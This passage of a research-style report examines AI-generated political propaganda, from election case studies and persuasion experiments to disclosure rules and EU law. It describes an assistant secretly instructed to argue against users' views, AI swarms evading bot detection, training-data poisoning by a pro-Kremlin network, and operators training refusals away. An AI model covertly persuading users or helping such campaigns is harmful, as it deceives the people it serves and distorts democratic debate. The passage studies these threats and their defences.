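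Defenders in both countries had expected many deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images of candidates, but saw relatively few. The Indian creators wanted to persuade more than to deceive, and many made their use of AI obvious to avoid the legal trouble or damage to their reputation that a convincing fake could bring. Much of their work promoted a candidate instead of attacking an opponent.

In Taiwan, defenders saw deception as one part of a broader effort to make certain views look more common than they were. A campaign can do this without making false statements, by having many accounts express the same opinion in different words. People in both countries also said that AI made it easier to work in several languages and to turn text into audio or video, and that it made coordinated posts harder to recognise.

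Daepp and colleagues use the term "precision propaganda" for tailoring messages to narrow audiences, and the people they interviewed described such use. But interviews can't show how common it was or whether it persuaded anyone. The Taiwanese defenders were inferring the aims of operators they had never met. The Indian creators were describing their own work, which they might have preferred to call persuasion rather than propaganda. The researchers also found participants through expert advice and personal referrals, so they could have heard different accounts if they had started with other contacts.

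Despite these limits, the interviews suggest that propagandists mainly want to save time and reach more people. If so, checking whether images are real will miss most of what they do.

### The 2026 US midterms

American campaigns used AI on a large scale before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and much of the material did not disclose it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project called its count almost certainly too low. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reported these figures in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

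The campaigns spent an average of about $620,000 per advertisement, putting a lot of money behind a few advertisements rather than making 100,000 cheap versions. Xinhua's examples rely on invented scenes, such as a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton. A count like this would probably miss AI-written emails and text messages, which would be easier to tailor, because nobody can reliably tell whether a model wrote a short text.

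*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg story, also reports covert foreign activity. It cites people familiar with US intelligence, who said that Russia was trying to discredit politicians who had supported Ukraine, China was targeting particular races, and Iran was attacking trust in the electoral system. US officials feared that these countries would use models to plan and run whole campaigns, as they had elsewhere, but it was unclear in October whether they were doing so. The New York Times had reported in September that Russian operations included AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026).

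None of this shows that a foreign sponsor framed one argument differently for different American voters. The best-documented foreign case used a simple false accusation. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably made with AI, that accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. More than 850,000 people saw the video within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

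No one knows how many viewers believed the accusation or whether it affected their votes. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating it when asked about Talarico, so it could also reach people who had never seen the video.

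## Whether mass production reaches and changes the public

A campaign can publish 100,000 messages and leave public opinion where it was, because people have to come across a message and read it before it can persuade them. The effect on a whole population is therefore a product of four quantities:

population effect = share of people reached × share of those who read the message × average effect per reader × share of the effect that lasts

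Suppose, for illustration, that a sponsor's carbon tax messages reach 5% of a country's adults and that 30% of those people read them. GPT-4o's static messages moved British readers by 6.1 points, and 40% is a reasonable round figure for the share of an effect that remains after a month. Average support for the tax would then be higher after a month by 0.05 × 0.30 × 6.1 × 0.40, or about 0.04 points, for example rising from 50 to 50.04.

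In a country of 50 million adults, 750,000 people would have read a message, and a month later those readers would be about 2.4 points more favourable on average. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a pollster would have to survey about 3 million people before the campaign and another 3 million after it to distinguish the resulting change in the national average from chance. Steady polls therefore can't prove that a campaign had no effect.

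| Change to the example | Population effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.037 |
| Output doubles, but reach does not | 0.037 |
| Tailoring adds 5% to the effect per reader | 0.038 |
| Reach doubles | 0.073 |

Language models make messages cheap to produce, but the number of messages is not in the formula. Extra messages increase the total effect only if they reach more people, or if seeing more of them moves the same people further. Doubling the effect per reader would help as much as doubling reach, but it would be hard to achieve through better writing. Even the AI that beat elite debaters had only 1.7 times their effect.

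The formula also assumes that readers resemble experiment participants, who read because researchers pay them. But people who choose to open an article about a carbon tax may already support one.

### What attention costs

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and most experiments test only the second. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate both. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Keeping only 14% of the effect in the carbon tax example would reduce it from 0.037 points to about 0.005, although this counts some inattention twice, because the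 example already accounts for the share of people who read the message.

They also advertised on Meta's platforms for people willing to talk to a political chatbot. One advertisement offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

From these trials and a third on a survey platform, the researchers estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison heavily favours the chatbot because they assumed that its conversations would keep their full effect outside the survey, while the advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest of the expert guesses. With the median guess of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

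Uncertainty about reach also makes it hard to infer the effect on each person from a change in the population. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, estimates that the rhetoric persuaded 0.94% of those exposed if it reached everyone it could have reached. If it reached only a tenth of them, the estimate rises to about 9.45%.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion among people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

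For 1,422 of them, the assistant now had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everybody. It could add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

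Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the covert arguments a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, and an assistant can bring it up in conversations about jobs or money. But after five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert assistant had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's version of the platform. By the end, 40% of the covert group had still never encountered UBI.

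| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude (units on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on attitudes only just differs from zero, with a plausible range of 0.000 to 0.069. The plausible effect on support for the monthly payment ranges from a drop of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.7.

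The covert assistant rarely got to speak about UBI, but that explains only part of the gap between its effect and that of an overt conversation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected no one else, its effect on the people it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068. Full exposure would therefore have doubled the average effect, and one overt conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive.

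The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Their effect also had time to fade before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

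More exposure did not seem to make the assistant more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to persuade them. People in the top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the top third's attitudes moved no further. The models could persuade people in a separate test, where single conversations with the platform's two models shifted views of UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

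Users with the covert assistant also rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its assistant argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice and leave.

Some features of the experiment may have made covert persuasion look weaker than it could be. Participants knew they might encounter persuasive information, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. Other features may have made it look stronger, such as the payments for frequent use and the choice of an issue on which people have few settled opinions. The researchers dropped a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how long either effect lasted.

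### From chatbots to posts and articles

The figure of 0.034 does not apply to propaganda in a news feed. A feed can show people a post supporting a carbon tax even if they never raised the subject. The post's sponsor usually hides who it is but not what it supports, so it can use all 200 words to argue openly. Both differences should make a post more persuasive than a passing remark by an assistant.

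But the assistant's users had agreed to come back every week and read its answers. Propagandists lack this advantage, because their posts compete with everything else in the feed, and most people can scroll past them in a second.

The same researchers, studying the same issue with the same pool of people, found an effect ten times as large when they assigned people a persuasive conversation as when they let them go about their usual activities. Experiments that require people to read a static message probably overstate its effect too, but a chatbot study can't show by how much. A comparable test would randomly insert AI-written posts into people's real feeds for several weeks.

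### Why exposure may be the bottleneck

A December 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that an ordinary message seen by many people will usually have more effect than an excellent one with an ordinary audience, because audience size varies much more than persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

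Earlier evidence fits this well. In the British experiments, the best of the eight strategies moved people about 1.6 times as far as the worst. A user linked to Rybar generated posts from a single prompt, and one of them had over 2,600 times as many views as another.

Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election is the best-studied case of foreign propaganda on social media. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. They estimate that at least 32 million US users could have seen posts from Russian accounts in the eight months before the vote.

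The total number of exposures was large, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of them, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, an average timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median timeline contained none. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as over the whole period, the least exposed 90% of users each received an average of about one Russian post every 11 days.

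People who called themselves strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents did. Much of the propaganda therefore went to people who probably already supported Donald Trump, the candidate it favoured. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is good evidence against a large effect on the average Twitter user, but nobody assigned the posts at random, and users may not have read every post in their timelines. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes an earlier study with the same difficulty. That study surveyed Twitter users in 2017 and found that interacting with Russian accounts had no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. The people who interacted with those accounts tended to be polarised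 already, which leaves less room for change and makes any effect harder to isolate.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to AI in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect that most people will still consume little political news, whoever writes it, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. They see more danger in AI helping organisations that previously lacked the staff to produce propaganda or monitor people, and in states building their preferred narratives into the models themselves. Velez also co-wrote this essay, so it is not entirely independent of the field experiment.

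### Can coordinated AI accounts create their own audience?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, accept the findings about 2016 but argue that the cost, slow pace and limited experimentation of a campaign run by people held the Russian operation back, and that AI can remove those limits. They describe a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a common goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision.

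Such a swarm could change every term in the formula. Its accounts could find receptive communities, gain followers there and like each other's posts until a platform's ranking system showed the posts to more people. They could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that drew the most responses. A reader who saw the same opinion from dozens of apparently unconnected accounts might take it for the majority view, which could make it more persuasive. By posting for months, the accounts could renew a message's effect as it faded.

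Schroeder and colleagues present these pathways as conditional on how platforms rank posts and what they remove. There is evidence for some parts of the pathways. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experimental network in which people followed an AI account that argued for accurate beliefs. They also tended to follow other people whose views were closer to the account's. Both happened even though 51% of participants reported having interacted with a bot. An AI account can therefore attract human followers and influence whom else they follow, at least in a network set up by researchers and when its message is true.

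Repetition, which CopyPasta campaigns use to make claims more believable, works much better on some people than on others. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, found this in 108,600 judgments of whether statements were true, from two experiments, each with five sessions over 33 days. Repetition can also put people off. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw climate change messages. Those hostile to scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support climate policies, while those who respected it became more supportive.

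There is less evidence that false consensus persuades people. In the British experiments, chatbots that told people others agreed were no more persuasive than chatbots given a plain instruction. However, hearing one chatbot describe public opinion is a poor substitute for seeing many people agree, which the experiments did not test.

*The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) offers a better argument for sheer volume. If attitudes depend on the average of what people read rather than the total, one more message will do little, even where everything they read matters a great deal. Suppose someone reads ten articles a year about a carbon tax, five of them in favour. One extra favourable article raises the favourable share from 50% to 55%, while forty extra ones raise it to 90%. Experiments that add a single message would miss most of the effect that many messages could have. But the extra articles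 have to reach the same person, and in 2016 posts from national news media alone outnumbered Russian posts by about 25 to 1.

The dispute is mainly about whether fake accounts can win real people's attention. Those in the documented campaigns mostly haven't. The technology site Stuff reports on a network of about 1,100 fake accounts on X that published machine-written text, mostly about cryptocurrency, and liked and reposted each other's work. A detection tool called Botometer failed to identify them. Escaping detection helps a propagandist, but fake accounts don't reach voters by promoting each other's posts.

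Most documented campaigns are not yet swarms, either. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes between accounts that have separate identities but that people still largely direct, and systems that adapt their own tactics and, at the most advanced level, revise their intermediate goals. The operators in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports mostly used models to write, plan and build software, while people ran the campaigns. These cases may therefore be a poor guide to fully autonomous systems, which could learn from their failures much faster.

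Propaganda can also reach people without winning any followers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its main audience appears to be the programs that collect text for training language models. If a chatbot repeats the content, its users get it from a source they may trust more than an unknown website.

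### Small shifts and close votes

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny effect could decide an election if the result is close enough. Their covert assistant shifted support for the monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point. If that estimate is correct and a fifth of voters used such an assistant, support across the electorate would shift by 0.2 percentage points, which is more than the margin in some contests. A company that controls a popular chatbot would already have an audience.

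For an outside sponsor, the calculation is less favourable. Suppose 1.5% of 5 million voters read its messages and one reader in a hundred switches sides. Then 750 votes switch, which changes the margin by 1,500. The sponsor can rarely know in advance which contest will be that close, and other campaigns will be trying to persuade the same voters.

### When the other side answers

Most of the experiments gave people one side of an argument, whereas voters usually hear at least two. Chong and Druckman's weighted sum shows how rival frames can cancel each other. In the earlier example, emphasising children raised a reader's support for the carbon tax from 50 to 56, and emphasising the household budget, as an opponent's message about petrol prices might, lowered it to 44. Someone who reads both messages may end up with equal weights again and support of 50, even though each message would shift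 support by 6 points when tested alone.

This agrees with pre-AI research, which found small framing effects when people saw competing frames. Both sides can also use cheap AI writing. If every campaign in a country can produce 100,000 messages, many of the extra messages may only offset each other.

Opponents can also try to weaken a chatbot's influence by portraying it as biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a short message implying that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it 28% less successful at correcting people's beliefs. Participants who saw the message also pushed back more during the conversation. Earlier experiments did not include such warnings, so they may overstate how persuasive a chatbot would be in a partisan dispute.

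Opposing messages cancel out only if the same person hears both. If liberals see only the fairness message and drivers see only the one about petrol prices, each message keeps its full effect on its own readers, and the two groups move in opposite directions without this showing in the national average. One frame would also go unanswered if its side had much more money or reach. Facts may not cancel as neatly as emphasis does, because a reader who has learned that households get the revenue back still knows it after reading about petrol.

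### Getting supporters to act

A campaign may not need to change anyone's mind if it can get people who already agree to do something. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Language models talked to participants for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

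The share of people who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second than among people who had a conversation on a neutral subject. These are large effects on real behaviour, though signing takes little effort.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but the second experiment gave a similar result. In that experiment, the instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. An instruction that let the model combine all the strategies was the best for getting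 signatures, at 23.7 points.

Attitudes changed most among people who did not yet support the cause, while behaviour changed most among existing supporters. This suggests that sending the Russian posts of 2016 to committed Republicans was a poor way to convert voters but a sensible way to mobilise them, although Eady and colleagues found no sign that the posts affected voting.

The calculation also changes when messages lead people to act. A signature does not fade, so the last term of the formula drops out, and political pressure often depends on how many people act rather than on average opinion. Suppose 1.5% of a million adults read a call to protest and one reader in a hundred turns up. That would put 150 people outside a town hall, too few for an opinion poll to detect. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, because these experiments tested conversations rather than posts. Hackenburg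 and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all, more than finding the right technique.

### Harms that an average leaves out

The formula averages over everybody, so a strong effect on a small group almost disappears. Survey experiments have shown that AI-written moral arguments can strengthen people's convictions, which is the clearest example of such an effect. It is much less clear whether this happens outside surveys. In the 2016 data, a few users received enormous numbers of posts, but 1% of the 1,496 respondents is only about 15 people, far too few to show how heavy exposure affected them.

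Distrust is another possible harm, and it can grow even if nobody believes the propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of fake accounts makes people doubt real ones. In the network experiment, 22% of people in the control group also thought they had interacted with a bot, which may be a sign of this doubt. In the field experiment, covert persuasion made the assistant seem more biased but did not detectably reduce overall trust in it. Neither result shows that AI propaganda has lowered trust across a society.

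Harassment can work without reaching a large audience or changing public opinion. If a swarm sends thousands of abusive messages to one journalist and that journalist stops writing, the harassment has worked. Schroeder and colleagues say swarms could do this cheaply, but they don't measure how often it happens.

The fear that groups will stop seeing the same arguments has the least direct evidence. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes a scenario in which many groups use advanced persuasion tools and the world splits into isolated "epistemic communities" that exchange little with each other. The French agency that slanted one story in opposite directions produced the kind of material that could contribute to this split, but few people seem to have read it. In the Twitter data, Republicans and Democrats received very different amounts of Russian propaganda. Both also received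 far more posts from national news media, some of which both parties may have seen, though the study did not measure the overlap.

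## What labels, warnings, counter-messages and rules can do

A developer can train its model to refuse to write the three carbon tax messages in the running example. Opponents can answer the messages once they circulate, and a platform can put a label or a warning beside them. Lawmakers can require some of these steps. Researchers have tested labels and warnings far more thoroughly than the other defences.

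### Labels that name AI as the author

The first experiments on labels mostly asked people how good a message seemed. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023), 142 people aged 18 to 24 rated 30 messages against vaping. Bloom, a freely downloadable language model, wrote half of them, and the rest were tweets by people. Without labels, the AI messages scored 4.31 out of 5 for discouraging vaping and the tweets 4.18. With accurate labels, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21. The labels removed most of the AI messages' small lead but did not significantly change how people ranked the messages. In a follow-up, labels made people with moderately negative attitudes towards AI less likely to prefer AI messages.

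Readers can rate a message lower and still be persuaded by it, so newer experiments also measure attitudes. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were not told who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (margin of error about ±1.8 points), so such a label probably removes less than a fifth of the effect. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

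Calling the model an "expert" may have softened the label. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a plainer label in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Half of them saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it. Its effect on perceived accuracy was about the same whether the article gave one side or both. Every participant read an article, so the experiment can't show how persuasive the text itself was.

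Labels seem to do more for pictures than for text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested them on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. An image works as evidence that something happened, so a reader who learns that a model made it has a reason to doubt the event. But learning that a model wrote an argument, such as that a carbon tax makes polluters pay, doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

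Who readers think wrote a message may matter more when they have to rely on the writer's judgment. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know the source. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 554-person experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human.

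### Why people can dislike AI persuasion and still listen to it

People object to political persuasion by machines when researchers ask them directly. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about an opposing campaign on that issue that wanted to talk to them. The campaign used either a human or a chatbot, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade.

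In both countries, people judged the chatbot worse on five of six measures. For example, they rated it more than half a unit less acceptable on a seven-point scale and thought less of the organisation behind it. But they were about as willing to join the conversation, with differences of 0.02 and −0.03 units. They only imagined the encounter, and people may behave differently when a campaign contacts them.

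Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *Receptive to AI*. In each experiment, all participants read the same message, which argued against their own view. In one, 665 people read a message about gun control and were told that either an AI model or an advocacy group had written it. Those who believed it came from AI were more receptive to the opposing position and more willing to share the message. They also felt warmer towards the other side, at 40.5 out of 100 compared with 36.0. In other experiments, participants thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than a human author, even when the human was an expert.

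These results fit together once the comparisons are clear:

| Study | Comparison | What changed | What did not detectably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Schmälzle | Labels or no labels | AI's lead in ratings shrank | Ranking of messages |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label or no label | – | Attitudes, perceived accuracy, sharing |
| Wang and colleagues | AI label or no label | Lower perceived accuracy and interest | Policy support |
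| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Chatbot or human campaigner | Chatbot less acceptable | Willingness to take part |
| Lu and colleagues | AI or human author | More openness to the opposing view | – |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked whether campaigns ought to use chatbots, but a person can object to that use and still find a chatbot's argument convincing. Lu and colleagues compared AI with human authors whom readers suspected of having an agenda, which may have made the AI look better by comparison. A labelling law usually applies to text that would otherwise have no named author, and labelling such text as AI-written has little effect on attitudes compared with leaving it unlabelled.

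The results from Lu and colleagues also suggest why an AI label is a poor warning. If people assume that a machine isn't trying to persuade them, learning that a machine wrote the text gives them no reason to be on guard. Their openness could help someone who wants partisans to hear each other out. But Tormala cautions in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) that the findings don't depend on whether the information is accurate. A propagandist could therefore benefit from the same openness.

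### Warnings about the purpose of a message

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compares an AI label with a warning about the chatbot's purpose. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot gave facts and evidence for an assigned side, and all participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind it. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue, how to argue it, and to hide its persuasive goal.

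| Disclosure | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing people the instructions halved the effect. People who saw them argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it.

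Some of that reaction may have come from learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of learning the goal itself. A sponsor who had to publish the chatbot's instructions would probably leave that one out.

A general warning can work without naming a sponsor. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can sound confident, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. Then 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment, and 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5 in a second. The models usually argued against the person's initial view.

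Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. Their figures in points suggest a reduction of only about a quarter, since views moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning and the warnings lowered this by 2.1 points. The two averaging methods probably weight the experiments and topics differently. The evidence that the warnings helped is good, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the range suggests.

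Telling people which side the model would argue for did not detectably add to the effect of the general warning. The warnings also did not significantly lower trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely.

Longer training may help too. According to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise in which people played the part of a language model being trained made them less susceptible to AI persuasion. Participants also said they understood AI better afterward, but this did not explain why they were less susceptible.

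A warning can affect people without convincing them that a particular message is manipulative. They may respond just as strongly to a claim that the model belongs to the other political side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, argued for the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

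Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 without a warning, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

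The warning had a drawback because it made people less receptive to a correction. The literacy warning might do the same. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it makes people better at telling honest arguments from manipulative ones or only harder to persuade.

All these warnings came just before a conversation, and none of the experiments tested them on a static message in a social media feed, where people may scroll past a warning as quickly as past the post. Warnings may also become less effective once people have seen the same one many times. In the earlier population example, a warning that halved the persuasive effect on every reader would reduce the rise in support for the carbon tax from 0.037 points to about 0.018. But a hidden sponsor will not add the warning, so a platform, a school or a public campaign would have to provide it.

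### Answering with counter-messages

Opponents of a campaign can also use language models to write replies. Most research on AI-written replies concerns counterspeech, the practice of answering hateful or abusive posts instead of deleting them. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested whether it helps to tailor replies to the conversation and the person.

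Researchers collected 128 toxic comments from American political forums on Reddit and had versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model, reply to them. The generic version was given only the comment. Others were also given the preceding messages or the commenter's past posts, and some had extra training on replies to hate speech or on ordinary Reddit conversations. Almost 4,800 people rated replies from seven versions.

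The best results came from the ordinary model with extra context. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply thought that a version given the preceding messages and ten of the commenter's past posts was more likely than the generic one to persuade the commenter to be civil. Raters who also saw the context judged only the version given the preceding messages and no past posts to be significantly more persuasive.

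All four retrained versions did worse than the generic one. One had the same context as the best version in the first group, but 91% of its replies did not appeal for better behaviour and 9% were themselves toxic, so the retraining rather than the context seems to have caused the failure. Automatic scores had ranked this version among the best, so an organisation that relied on them could have sent out thousands of bad replies.

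The raters were guessing how a reply would affect somebody else, and nobody measured whether the people who wrote the toxic comments changed. A field experiment by Bär and colleagues, which Cima and colleagues cite, measured behaviour and found that replies fitted to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. As with tailored propaganda, a message fitted to its reader does not necessarily work better than a generic one.

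Propaganda also calls for a different kind of reply. The three carbon tax messages are already polite, so asking their author to be civil would not help. A useful reply would supply what they leave out, such as the tax's effect on the price of petrol, and it wouldn't have to accuse anyone of lying. Rival frames can offset each other when the same person reads both.

A counter-message has to reach the people who read the original message. A model can write 100,000 counter-messages for about the same price as 100,000 propaganda messages, but they all compete for readers' limited attention. Replying directly to a post helps because the reply appears in the same place, but it may also draw more attention to the post.

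### Stopping a campaign at the model

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid covert influence operations and close the accounts of customers they catch running them. Their models also refuse some requests, though not consistently, as the earlier test with propaganda articles showed.

A model can base a refusal only on the information it receives. A climate charity might ask it to "write a case for a carbon tax that will appeal to conservatives", and a hidden sponsor could send the same request. Refusing all such requests would turn away far more honest users than propagandists. Careful propagandists would avoid a narrower rule against requests that mention deception by leaving the deception out.

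A developer can learn much more from an account's whole history than from any single text, for example when an operator asks for fake biographies, posts in the voices of 50 invented people and a progress report for a ministry. Developers have found many of the campaigns they removed by looking at account histories, and their published reports give other companies clues to look for. But this method requires developers to monitor what their customers write, including journalists and opposition activists.

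An operator who loses an account can open another or switch to an open-weight model. With a downloaded model, there is no account to close, and the developer can't see the requests. Retraining the model to refuse propaganda requests doesn't help either, because the operator can keep an earlier version or train the refusals away. The operator would also lose little persuasive power by switching, since small models that write coherently are almost as persuasive as large ones in static messages.

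Bans are still worth having because they interrupt campaigns, force operators to rebuild and sometimes expose them before they have an audience. They work best against people who need a leading company's model for planning or software, and worst against those who only want short texts. A social media platform can also act against a campaign whose texts came from a downloaded model, because the campaign still needs accounts to spread them.

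### What European law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems, and Regulation 2024/900 regulates political advertising. The main provisions that bear on AI-written propaganda are:

| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | In force |
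| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI | In force since 2 August |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read | In force since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who use AI must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | In force since 2 August, with exemptions |
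| AI Act, high-risk rules | Extra duties for systems intended to influence elections or how people vote | Postponed |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor, with limits on targeting | In force |

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026. As the law firm Cobalt explains, it extended the deadlines for high-risk systems but left the start of the transparency duties at 2 August. Providers of systems already on the market before that date, however, had until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that this delay did not apply to the duties on chatbots and deepfakes.

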